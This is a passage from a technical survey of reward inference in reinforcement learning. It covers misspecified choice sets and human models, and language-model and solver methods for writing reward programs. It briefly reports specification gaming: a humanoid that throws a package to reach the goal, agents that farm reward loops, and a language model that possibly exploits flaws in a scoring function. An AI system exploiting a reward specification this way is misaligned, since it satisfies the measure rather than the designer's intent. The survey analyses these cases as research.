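A demonstration is evidence about a reward only when compared with what else the expert could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when inference uses the wrong set of alternatives.

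They simulated a person in four 20×20 grid worlds containing lava and a goal. The person chose the best demonstration from a limited set, and the inference assumed a different set. Freedman and colleagues ran 24 cases for each kind of mismatch. They measured regret as the return lost compared with inference that used the correct set:

| Demonstrations the inference assumes were possible | Was the best one available to the person? | Mean regret |
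|---|---|---|
| Only some of the available ones | Yes | 0.04 |
| All the available ones and others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of the available ones and others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All the available ones and others | No | 0.228 |
| Some of the available ones and others | No | 2.059 |

Negative regret means that the wrong assumption happened to help. The median was 0 in every row, so most mistakes did not change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. But the worst-case regret in the last row was 24.7.

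Suppose, for example, that an expert can take only a 12-step or a 14-step route and sensibly chooses 12, but the designer assumes the options were 6, 8 and 12 steps. The expert then seems to have chosen the longest route, so the inferred reward favors extra steps, and a more negative c always fits better. If the designer adds the 14-step route to the assumed options, the best fit is finite but still negative, at c ≈ −0.23. Requiring c ≥ 0 stops the value at 0.

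Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options instead of too few. Zhou and Li's trajectory model already does this in principle, because it includes every possible trajectory in the maze. The sign constraints in a sketch also help prevent inferring the opposite of what the expert wants.

Instructions can also restrict the options an expert considers. In another of Freedman and colleagues' grid worlds, the person considered only demonstrations that ended at the goal, although the best one avoided the lava and stopped elsewhere. The inference treated that option as one the person had considered and rejected, and the regret was 0.666. Designers should expect this problem if they ask experts to always finish a task that is sometimes not worth finishing.

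### How small errors can become large ones

Nobody has an exact model of how people behave, so it matters whether an approximate one is good enough. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging and one encouraging result in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

Hong and colleagues' discouraging result concerns tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any assumed model of the demonstrator and any set of demonstrations, they can construct a demonstrator whose behaviour is as close to the model as desired, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward parameters exceeds half the largest possible. They do this by changing the demonstrator's probabilities only at the exact actions in the data. They consider such a demonstrator unlikely in practice.

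The encouraging result needs an extra assumption, that the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in the reward parameters, both for the person and for the model. Let m measure how strongly it curves. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/m) × average error in the model of the person

where the error in the model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, averaged over the states the person visits. Halving that error halves the bound.

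Hong and colleagues tested this with simulated people who were short-sighted, underestimated randomness or were still learning. They also collected demonstrations from 10 real people playing Lunar Lander, who often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The error in the inferred reward fell as the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards the way these people played. Each experiment had only one unknown reward parameter, such as the position of the landing pad, whereas a sketch usually has several.

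The encouraging result also does not cover some sketches. Roughly, the concavity assumption means that if raising a parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. The limit on door-closing penalties in Door-Key breaks this rule, because a penalty raised past the limit disappears altogether. The bound also fails for the Door-Key sketch if successful demonstrations cannot separate the rewards for its stages, because some directions then have no curvature.

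Other theoretical work is more pessimistic. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out how far a demonstrator can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward becomes faulty. Their later analysis of partial identifiability found that a model of a perfectly optimal expert tolerates no misspecification, while the usual models of a noisy expert tolerate several kinds. That favours the exponential model, which Zhou and Li use for inference, over assuming that the expert is optimal.

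But noisy models are not safe in general. Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the reward. Hong and colleagues' optimism depends on their curvature assumption and on the assumption that the demonstrations identify a single reward. A designer who cannot verify either assumption should test the sensitivity directly, by repeating the inference with a different discount factor or level of noise for the expert and seeing which holes change value.

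### When the agent cannot do what the expert did

Poor results do not always mean that the reward is wrong. Sometimes no policy available to the learner matches the expert's. For example, a person might cross a narrow gap that a robot is too wide for, or see parts of a maze that the agent cannot. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*.

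They separate the resulting loss, which better algorithms and more computation cannot remove, from errors due to limited data or imperfect training. Their method, GUITAR, limits how quickly this loss grows with task length. The bound on this loss is Hε, where H is the task length and ε measures how far the learner's available policies fall short of the best possible improvement in the states the expert visits. For a given ε, doubling the task length doubles this bound instead of quadrupling it.

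To save time, some IRL methods start training episodes from states in the expert's demonstrations. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that this wastes effort on states the learner can't reach. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to solve a maze in which a barrier blocked the expert's route. They found that learning improved when episodes started from states that a good but achievable policy would visit. Such states can come from recordings of a less skilled robot with the same abilities as the learner.

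The theory assumes that the true reward is among the candidates, so it doesn't cover sketches that omit it. A designer can compare how much the expert and the agent earn under the completed reward, which can help distinguish a faulty reward from an agent that falls short. If the expert earns more, the agent may be unable to do what the expert does or may need more training. If the agent earns more while behaving badly, the reward is at fault.

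### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest repair is to add the missing event. It needs a detector and another hole, and the new hole needs evidence of its own. In the carpet example, the probability of the detour with a carpet penalty p is

P(detour) = 1 / (1 + exp(4c − p))

The fit depends only on p − 4c, so a penalty p of 3 with a step cost c of 0.1 fits exactly as well as a penalty of 7 with a step cost of 1.1. Demonstrations in rooms without a carpet would help determine c, and demonstrations in rooms with longer detours would show how far the expert will go to avoid the carpet.

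If a reward amount is wrong only in some situations, the designer can give each situation its own hole or let the amount depend on a counter. In KeyCorridor, adding counters to the plain reward machine improved training without changing any of the numbers. Inference becomes harder if the new hole is in a guard.

A designer who can't name what is missing could add a neural network g to the program's reward and train it to fit whatever the program does not. Glazer and colleagues take a similar approach, combining a task reward with a learned reward. This residual term would fit the carpet demonstrations easily, but the network might penalize the area of floor under the carpet instead of the carpet itself. If someone then moved the carpet, the robot would avoid the bare floor where it had been and drive over the carpet in its new place.

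A residual g can also undo the protection that constraints provide. If g can add as little as 0.01 per step, an agent that walks back and forth for 1,000 steps can collect a reward of 10, ten times the usual goal reward. Limiting g to zero or negative values prevents it from creating such a loop and still allows a carpet penalty. Restricting g to potential shaping also prevents loops, but shaping could not keep the robot off the carpet because it leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

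The network may be more useful as a diagnostic tool. The 2022 method by Zhou and Li already trains a neural reward alongside the program. A designer could look for situations where the neural reward is consistently much lower than the program's. Driving onto the carpet should stand out, because the expert never does it. Some differences will appear even with a correct sketch, since the neural reward reflects how predictable the expert's actions are. Nobody appears to have tested this.

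### Teaching a new feature

People can also teach the missing feature directly. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, use low confidence in a person's correction as a signal to ask for help. The method, FERL, then works as follows:

1. The person moves the robot from a place where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from above a laptop to a safe distance away. They repeat this from several starting points. Bobu and colleagues call each movement a feature trace.
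2. A neural network learns a value between 0 and 1 for each state. It trains on pairs of states, with earlier states in a trace scoring higher than later ones. All starting points should score about the same, and so should all end points.
3. The robot adds the new feature to its reward with a weight of 0, then uses the original correction to update the weight.

A few traces provide a lot of training data. Ten traces of 20 states each give 1,900 comparisons within traces and 90 between their starting points and end points. A full demonstration, by contrast, mixes the missing feature with everything else the person cares about.

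Bobu and colleagues taught a robot arm six features, including distance from a laptop and keeping a cup upright. They found that FERL needed less human input than deep IRL, which learns a neural reward from demonstrations, and that its rewards generalised better. But training on positions and orientations together was difficult because the network learned accidental correlations between them. They therefore gave it only one kind of input for each feature, so someone had to know which kind was relevant.

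The original method responds to corrections while the robot is working. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends it to learning from demonstrations. The person teaches each feature separately and then demonstrates how to combine them, which is closer to how a designer would use a sketch.

A sketch needs events, so the designer would have to turn the learned value into one, for instance by treating any value above 0.5 as "on the carpet". This detector for the missing event may be unreliable, so it needs testing in places the traces did not cover. The learned feature also depends only on the current state, so it could detect a carpet but not that the robot has just crossed it for the third time. The program would still need a counter for that.

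### Widening the structure

When two structures seem reasonable, the designer can keep both and compare them, for example by adding a hole that switches part of the program on or off. Each such hole doubles the number of possible structures, so five holes give 32.

Demonstrations may not be enough to choose between structures. In ObstructedMaze, for example, a switch for the hindsight block could easily have stayed on, because no problem appeared with two rooms. Inferring parameter values for each structure separately and training new agents in a larger maze is safer, but it multiplies the amount of training.

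A larger structure also makes mistakes harder to detect. Bobu and colleagues note that no model is guaranteed to include everything a person might care about. A more flexible model can explain almost any single demonstration, so it takes more varied demonstrations to show that something is missing. They also warn that repeatedly changing the model to fit new data can overfit it to the latest observations.

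### Does a rigid structure fail more visibly?

Defenders of sketches can argue that this rigidity is an advantage. If the designer leaves out an event, the sketch fits the demonstrations badly, which shows the designer that something is wrong. A neural reward can compensate for the omission without any such sign.

The carpet example supports this argument as long as c cannot be negative. The sketch then gives the detour a probability of only 0.5, whereas a neural reward could raise it close to 1 by penalising the floor under the carpet. But if c can be negative, the sketch also fits well, by rewarding the robot for wandering.

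Removing events from a working sketch gives a stricter test. Take the earlier calculation in which an agent in Door-Key can finish the task, pick up and drop the key repeatedly, or do nothing. Fix the total reward for a clean run at 2 and require the reward for picking up the key to be at least 0. The best possible fits are:

| Sketch | Highest probability of finishing | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
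| All five events | 0.88 | None |
| Without unlocking the door | 0.88 | None |
| Without dropping the key | 0.79 | The reward for picking up the key is stuck at 0 |

Removing the penalty for dropping the key produces the same warning as the missing carpet, but removing the reward for unlocking the door produces none, because the goal reward can make up the missing amount. The best behaviour stays the same, but the agent now gets no signal between finding the key and reaching the goal, and the designer would discover this only when training took longer.

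Neural rewards can show signs of failure too, as when the discriminator in Sestini and colleagues' experiments stopped making mistakes suspiciously early. With a sketch, the designer also knows where to start looking, because the suspicious hole has a name. This helps only if someone checks the inferred values against their limits.

No published experiment appears to compare the two approaches directly. Researchers could remove the same information from a sketch and from a neural reward's input, then ask designers who do not know what is missing to find the fault. Such a study would need to include faults like the hindsight block, which cause trouble only after the maze changes.

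## Letting a machine write or learn the structure

Every method described so far needs a person to write the program and decide where the holes go. A language model or a constraint solver can do part of that work. The most conservative methods have a language model write the program and leave only the numbers open. Others infer the whole program, or the states and transitions of a reward machine, from an expert's behaviour.

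### Holes that stand for code

A hole could also stand for a subexpression instead of a number, such as one side of the condition that decides whether closing the door earns a penalty. In Door-Key, that expression could combine ten basic terms (five event counts and five rewards) using addition and multiplication. The number of candidates grows quickly:

| Operations in the expression | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
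|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate expressions | 10 | 200 | 8,000 | 400,000 |

Some of these are duplicates, such as a + b and b + a, but the number still grows without them. A Gaussian sampler does not help, because no expression lies halfway between "number of closings" and "reward for unlocking". The inference has to search through separate programs, most of which make no sense for the task. A language model helps because it tends to propose expressions that do make sense, so the search can try far fewer.

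### A language model writes the program and ranks the results

Zeng, Mu and Shao (2024) argue in *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* that language models are better at identifying what a reward should depend on than at choosing its numerical values. In one earlier system, a model set a four-legged robot's torso height to 0.3 metres and, when asked why, called the value arbitrary.

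Their method asks GPT-4 to break the task into steps, list dos and don'ts for each, and write a Python reward function in which every number is an argument. This is a reward sketch in all but name, with the arguments as its holes. The method then repeats five steps:

1. An agent trains on the current reward for a while.
2. The method collects up to ten episodes, five from the latest policy and five older ones with a wide range of rewards.
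3. The language model ranks the episodes from short text descriptions, and the reward function ranks them by return.
4. The method keeps every pair on which the two rankings disagree, with the language model's order as the correct one, and adds an equal number of pairs on which they agree.
5. A random search looks for argument values that make these preferences more probable. The method adopts new values only if they reduce the disagreement.

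The probability of preferring episode A to episode B is

P(A over B) = exp(β·R(A)) / (exp(β·R(A)) + exp(β·R(B)))

with β = 0.9. This is the exponential trajectory model restricted to two trajectories, so there is no sum over all possible behaviour. The random search needs no gradient either, so in principle the arguments could sit inside guards.

These rankings can help divide the reward between the stages of Door-Key, as an expert's comparisons of unfinished episodes can. An agent in training produces many unfinished episodes. Raising the key's reward from 0 to 0.5 makes a ranking 1.2 times as likely to place an episode that ends with the key in hand above one in which the agent never touches it.

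However, the text descriptions cover only the last step of each episode. Zeng and colleagues note that the method therefore cannot judge tasks where the path matters, such as walking in an S shape. It could also miss a reward loop, because an agent that has dropped and picked up the key ten times looks the same at the last step as one that picked it up once, unless the program includes a counter.

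Sometimes the two rankings agree but the agent still fails. If its success rate is below a threshold, the language model outputs which arguments to raise or lower. The method uses only the direction of each change and searches for a value that keeps the rankings consistent.

In PickCube, a simulated task where a robot arm lifts a cube, agents trained on the model's initial numbers succeeded about 1% of the time. Updating only the numbers brought agents close to those trained on an expert's reward, so the structure was not at fault. In PushChair, the update raised the success rate from 69% to 84%. Using only the rankings gave 74%, and using only the suggested directions gave 76%.

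These results come from a reward that kept changing during training. The updates first favoured approaching the object, then grasping it, then moving it to the goal, much like a series of lessons. Zeng and colleagues warn that an agent trained only on the final values may not do as well. A designer who wants a single finished reward to reuse would have to test the final values separately.

The method also used far fewer tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) than Eureka, a 2023 method. Eureka has a language model write a batch of complete reward programs, trains an agent on each and returns the success rates to the model. Across three tasks, Zeng and colleagues used 16,000 to 131,000 tokens per task, compared with 65,000 to 1.3 million for Eureka, which failed almost completely on two of the tasks. But they trained Eureka's agents for only five epochs before each round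 of feedback, although they observed that visible progress often takes hundreds or thousands of epochs. The failures are therefore weak evidence of how Eureka would perform with enough training.

### Other ways to set the numbers

Two methods from 2025 also separate structure from numbers. R* recombines parts of different reward programs and then fits their parameters to pairs of trajectory segments. Critics written by a language model vote on which segment in each pair is better. URDP chooses reward components separately from their intensities, the numbers that scale them.

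*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to keep good reward components. Methods like Eureka rewrite the whole program each round and can lose them. MLREF stores named modules in a pool, each with a short description of its purpose, and a reward is a weighted sum of modules from the pool. After each round of training, the language model can add, delete, modify or rewrite individual modules. If every new version performs clearly worse than the best so far, the method returns to the previous pool.

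The weights come from the language model's proposals and from how closely each module's reward correlated with task performance during training. The correlation is weak evidence that a module helps. An agent that has learned to open a bottle probably touches the cap more often, so a reward for touching it would rise with performance even if that reward had not helped the agent learn.

Liu and colleagues tested MLREF on 17 simulated robot tasks. Its average score was 25.2% higher than the best competing method's in locomotion and 6.6% higher in manipulation, though it came first in only two of the ten manipulation tasks. They also removed parts of the method in three tasks. Removing the pool cut the average score to 73.2% of the full method's, but nearly all of the loss came from Block Stack, where results varied widely between runs. Removing it made no difference in Bottle Cap.

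The evidence for reuse is therefore limited. It also covers only reuse between rounds on the same task, since MLREF builds a new pool for each task.

### What task success leaves out

Zeng's method, R*, URDP and MLREF use no demonstrations. They rely instead on a language model's judgement, a measure of task success, or both, so they need no expert. But a success measure records only whether the agent reached the goal, while a demonstration also shows how the expert reached it.

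In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated humanoid the task of walking to a package, standing behind it, and pushing it to a goal while staying in contact with it. With a reward from Eureka, the humanoid threw the package to the goal, which counted as success.

Their own method, RDA, shows videos of the trained agent to a vision-language model, which scores each part of the instruction and explains what went wrong. In one round, the humanoid was pushing the package with its torso. RDA then changed the structure of the reward so that moving the package forward counted only while both hands touched it.

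| Four humanoid tasks | Follows the instruction | Reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| RDA | 0.70 | 0.42 |

GPT-4.1, not human raters, scored how well each method followed the instruction. On 12 shorter tabletop tasks, both methods scored at least 0.87 on both measures, so the gap mainly affects long tasks that an agent can complete in several ways.

Demonstrations of pushing with both hands would also have ruled out throwing, but only if the reward program could detect hand contact.

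### Inferring a whole program from demonstrations

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, return to demonstrations but leave the entire program open. The method has four steps:

1. A language model receives some expert trajectories and some from an agent acting at random. It writes an initial set of reward functions in Python, each of which takes a state and returns a number.
2. The method scores each function by how well it separates expert states from the others, which serve as negative examples.
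3. It picks a function, favouring those with high scores. The language model receives the code together with states that the function valued wrongly, and writes a corrected version. The best functions survive, and this step repeats for up to 100 generations.
4. An agent trains on the best function. Its trajectories join the negative examples, and the search starts again.

In one case, the first version of a program had the wrong codes for some colours and could not recognise boxes. Ten iterations later, the language model had fixed both problems.

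The score in step 2 is AIRL's objective with a program in place of the neural network. It adds logarithms of probabilities, so it can never be above 0. Sapora and colleagues report scores of 1.0, which they say means that every expert state has a higher reward than every negative state. The reported figure must therefore be a measure of accuracy, and it depends only on the order of the rewards. A function that gives 100 for success and 1 for everything else is as accurate as one that gives 2 for success and 1 for everything else.

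The main tests used BabyAI, a set of grid worlds based on MiniGrid in which the agent follows instructions such as "go to the red ball". Only the last state of each demonstration counted as an expert state, so the program mainly had to recognise a completed task. GRACE used eight demonstrations per task, while GAIL used 2,000. The table gives success rates for a selection of tasks:

| Task | True reward | GRACE | GAIL |
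|---|---|---|---|
| Open two doors in order | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Open the door at a given location | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Open a door | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Place an object between two others (new) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Sort two balls into two rooms (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One reward for many tasks | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.31 |

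GRACE matched or beat the true reward in 16 of the 20 individual tasks. It can beat the true reward because that reward is sparse, while the generated programs often reward progress as well.

Sapora and colleagues invented the three tasks marked "new" so that the language model could not have seen them in its training data. Agents given the true reward also failed at two of them, so only the matching-door task is informative. On that task, GRACE did much worse than the true reward. The other results may therefore depend on the model's familiarity with BabyAI, but one task is not enough to show this.

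GRACE's comparison with GAIL has the same weakness as Zhou and Li's. GAIL's reward model learned from images of the grid, while GRACE's programs read a symbolic grid that lists each object's type and colour.

GRACE also learned rewards for four simulated robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The table gives average returns:

| Robot | True reward | GRACE with GPT-4o | GAIL, 200 demonstrations | AIRL, 200 demonstrations |
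|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

Results are clearly weakest on Humanoid. Sapora and colleagues suspect the language model has trouble reasoning about the long lists of numbers that describe the robot's state.

Step 4, which adds negative examples from the trained agent, ran only in MuJoCo, but it might have helped in BabyAI too. In the two-door task, GRACE often proposed rewards that ignored the order of the doors. In the sorting task, some programs rewarded picking up and dropping both balls without checking where they landed. A random agent rarely makes such near misses, so the negative examples did not rule these programs out. A designer can supply a near miss by hand, such as a trajectory that opens the right doors in the wrong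 order.

### Scoring reward code on recorded data

Sun, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *PROF*, address offline learning, where the agent learns from recorded data and cannot try anything out. A language model receives a description of the task and writes five candidate reward functions. PROF scores each one using a single expert trajectory and no training:

score = ½ × (share of recorded trajectories that do not beat the expert + share of noisy copies that score below the expert)

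The noisy copies are 10,000 versions of the expert's trajectory with small random changes to the agent's observations and actions. PROF allows a 1% tolerance because some recorded trajectories may be as good as the expert's. The language model then compares the best and worst functions, explains the difference and writes improved versions.

A reward of 0 everywhere scores only 0.5, because the noisy copies tie with the expert. But a reward of 1 at every step can get a perfect score. In Half Cheetah, a simulated running task where every episode has the same length, this reward gives every trajectory the same return. The tolerance raises the expert's threshold by 1%, so all the other trajectories fall below it. The score therefore fails to rule out some useless rewards, and the method relies on the language model not to propose them.

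On nine locomotion datasets, agents trained with PROF scored a total of 724.8, compared with 692.4 for the original rewards and 713.3 for the best competing method. On six maze datasets, the totals were 409.4, 378.0 and 400.8. However, Sun and colleagues ran the whole procedure only once, so the five random seeds measure variation in the agent's training but not in the generated rewards. They also chose each expert trajectory by its true return, which a designer without a reward could not do.

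Performance peaked after one round of improvement in the locomotion tasks and two in the mazes, then declined, perhaps because the language model began to exploit flaws in the score.

### Learning a reward machine from behaviour

A reward machine has a finite number of internal states, so a solver can search for its structure systematically. Krug and Neider's algorithm does this from observed rewards, while Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, use only an expert's behaviour.

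In the coffee task, for example, an expert standing in a corridor heads for the coffee machine before fetching coffee and for the office afterwards. The expert behaves differently in the same place, so the two histories must have led to different internal states.

The algorithm collects every such pair of histories. It then uses a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values meeting a set of conditions, to find a machine that distinguishes the two histories in each pair. The search starts with one internal state and adds more until a solution exists, so the machine has as few states as possible. A final IRL step fits the reward for each transition.

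Shehab and colleagues prove that the result explains the expert's behaviour exactly if the histories are long enough. A sufficient length is

|S| · u²

where |S| is the number of environment states and u is an upper limit on the number of internal states. To see why, imagine running the true machine and a candidate side by side. There are at most |S| · u² combinations of environment state and internal states, so a longer history must repeat one. Cutting out the repeated part leaves a shorter history that ends in the same place and tells the two machines apart just as well.

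In a 4×4 grid where the agent patrols four rooms, the formula gives a history length of 256 steps, but 6 were enough. For an 8×8 Door-Key layout with 16,000 states and three internal states, the formula would give 144,000 steps.

The guarantee assumes that the expert follows the maximum causal entropy model and that the algorithm is given the exact probability of each action after each history. Ten demonstrations give only a very rough estimate of these probabilities. The algorithm also needs a labelling function that detects the relevant events.

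"Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories", a 2026 extension, removes the need for labels by having the solver also decide which environment states share a label. The same length is sufficient. In the patrol task, Shehab and colleagues recovered both the machine and the rooms, except for the names of labels and internal states.

The method requires a huge number of comparisons. With histories of up to 9 steps, the patrol task produced 414 million pairs, which took up nearly 25 GB. Shehab and colleagues therefore choose pairs on which about half of the remaining candidate machines disagree, and query the expert's policy only for those. After histories of 6 steps, 1,152 candidates remained, of which 36 were the correct machine under different names. If every query halved the number of candidates, five queries would leave only those 36.

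The method needed about 292,000 pairs and half the total running time. Most of the pairs came from the initial histories. It reached the right answer at a length of 13 or less in 96.6% of trials.

### Ambiguity and overfitting

A larger space of programs makes ambiguity worse. With a fixed Door-Key sketch, demonstrations do not determine how to divide the reward between stages. With GRACE, they also do not determine which events matter, and many programs can separate eight completed tasks from eight random episodes. The language model's prior about such tasks largely determines which program the search finds. This prior takes the place of the structure a designer would supply, but nobody has written it down or can check it.

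A solver at least uses an explicit criterion, choosing the smallest machine, but the smallest machine can still hide a distinction between states. In one task that Shehab and colleagues tested, a robot had to stack blocks in a certain order without passing through a forbidden arrangement. The true machine had separate internal states for success and for having broken the rule. The expert behaved randomly in both because nothing it did there could change its reward.

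With four internal states allowed, more than 1,000 machines fitted the behaviour. The smallest had three states and used the same one for both success and failure. It can still reward the two outcomes differently when they happen, but it keeps no record of which one occurred, which may matter if someone later extends the task.

Held-out data does not reliably reveal overfitting. GRACE's programs reached an accuracy of 1.0 on unseen trajectories in every BabyAI task, including the one with the matching door, where agents succeeded only 35% of the time. The held-out negatives came from random agents, so they contained few near misses. Similarly, when Liu and colleagues removed parts of MLREF, rewards that did well in short training runs often did worse in long ones. In both cases, judging the rewards properly required training new agents from scratch.

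### What each method costs

| Method | Evidence for the reward | Agent training during the search | Other cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Model rankings, success rate | One run, with a changing reward | 16,000–131,000 tokens in three tasks |
| MLREF | Success, model's proposed weights | 81 runs | Several model calls per run |
| RDA | Model's assessment of videos | 20 or 40 runs | Video analysis for every agent |
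| GRACE | Demonstrations, negative examples | None in BabyAI, ten rounds in MuJoCo | About 2,000 model calls per MuJoCo task |
| PROF | One demonstration, recorded data | None | A few dozen model calls |
| Reward machine, known labels | Expert's exact policy | None | Up to 7 seconds of solver time, plus setup |
| Reward machine, unknown labels | Expert's exact policy | None | About an hour for a 16-state grid |

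The methods that need less training rely on evidence that a designer may not have, such as a large set of recorded trajectories or an expert's exact policy. Zhou and Li's inference falls between these extremes, using one training run and one to ten demonstrations, but a person has to write the sketch.

### Reading a machine-written reward

People can read GRACE's programs and find faults in them. One BabyAI reward printed by Sapora and colleagues gives 100 when the agent faces the target object and 1/(1 + d) at every other step, where d is the distance to the target. An agent that stands next to the target and looks away therefore earns 0.5 per step. The discount factor used in BabyAI is 0.999, so waiting one step reduces the value of the final 100 by only 0.1. The agent earns most by waiting beside the target and turning to face it just before time runs out.

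The accuracy score cannot detect this because it compares single states, not whole episodes. A success rate can also miss it, since an agent that waits still finishes the task.

A designer could fix the fault by turning the program back into a sketch. Replace 100 with ?1 and the distance reward with ?2/(1 + d). Waiting next to the target then earns ?2/2 per step and costs 0.001 · ?1, so the constraint is

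?2 ≤ 0.002 · ?1

If success is worth 100, ?2 can be at most 0.2. Demonstrations could then set the values within that limit. ELEMENTAL, which fits weights to features written by a vision-language model, is a simpler version of this combination. Nobody appears to have tried the combination with constraints and guards.

Comments in generated code also need checking. In the printed Hopper reward, a comment describes a bonus for negative values of the first feature. The code instead adds twice the feature's value, which is a penalty when the value is negative, and a later line penalises negative values again. The reward is highest when the feature is 0. Such errors are harder to notice because the features are numbered, not named.

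Reward machines learned without labels have a similar problem. The solver can group four grid cells under label 2, but a person has to work out that they are a danger zone. MLREF's modules are easier to follow because each has a name and a description, although a description can be wrong, just as a comment can.

### Stronger language models

All these experiments used language models much weaker than the best available in December 2026. Zeng and colleagues used a 2023 version of GPT-4, GRACE used GPT-4o and Qwen3-Coder-30B, and MLREF used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, probably the newest model in any of them.

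The choice of model mattered a lot in some cases but hardly at all in others. When Liu and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with GPT-4o, the average score across three tasks fell to 40.9% of the original. Most of the drop came from two tasks, including Bottle Cap, where performance fell from 0.987 to 0.041. By contrast, GRACE's two models performed about equally well in MuJoCo, and PROF gave similar results with GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

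Stronger models should make fewer mistakes like the reversed sign in the Hopper reward, and they may choose better numbers from the start. But they cannot recover information missing from the demonstrations. In the block-stacking task, the expert behaves identically after success and after breaking the rule, so no model can use that behaviour to distinguish the two states. A better model might guess the difference from a written instruction, but the designer would need to check that guess like any other assumption in the program.
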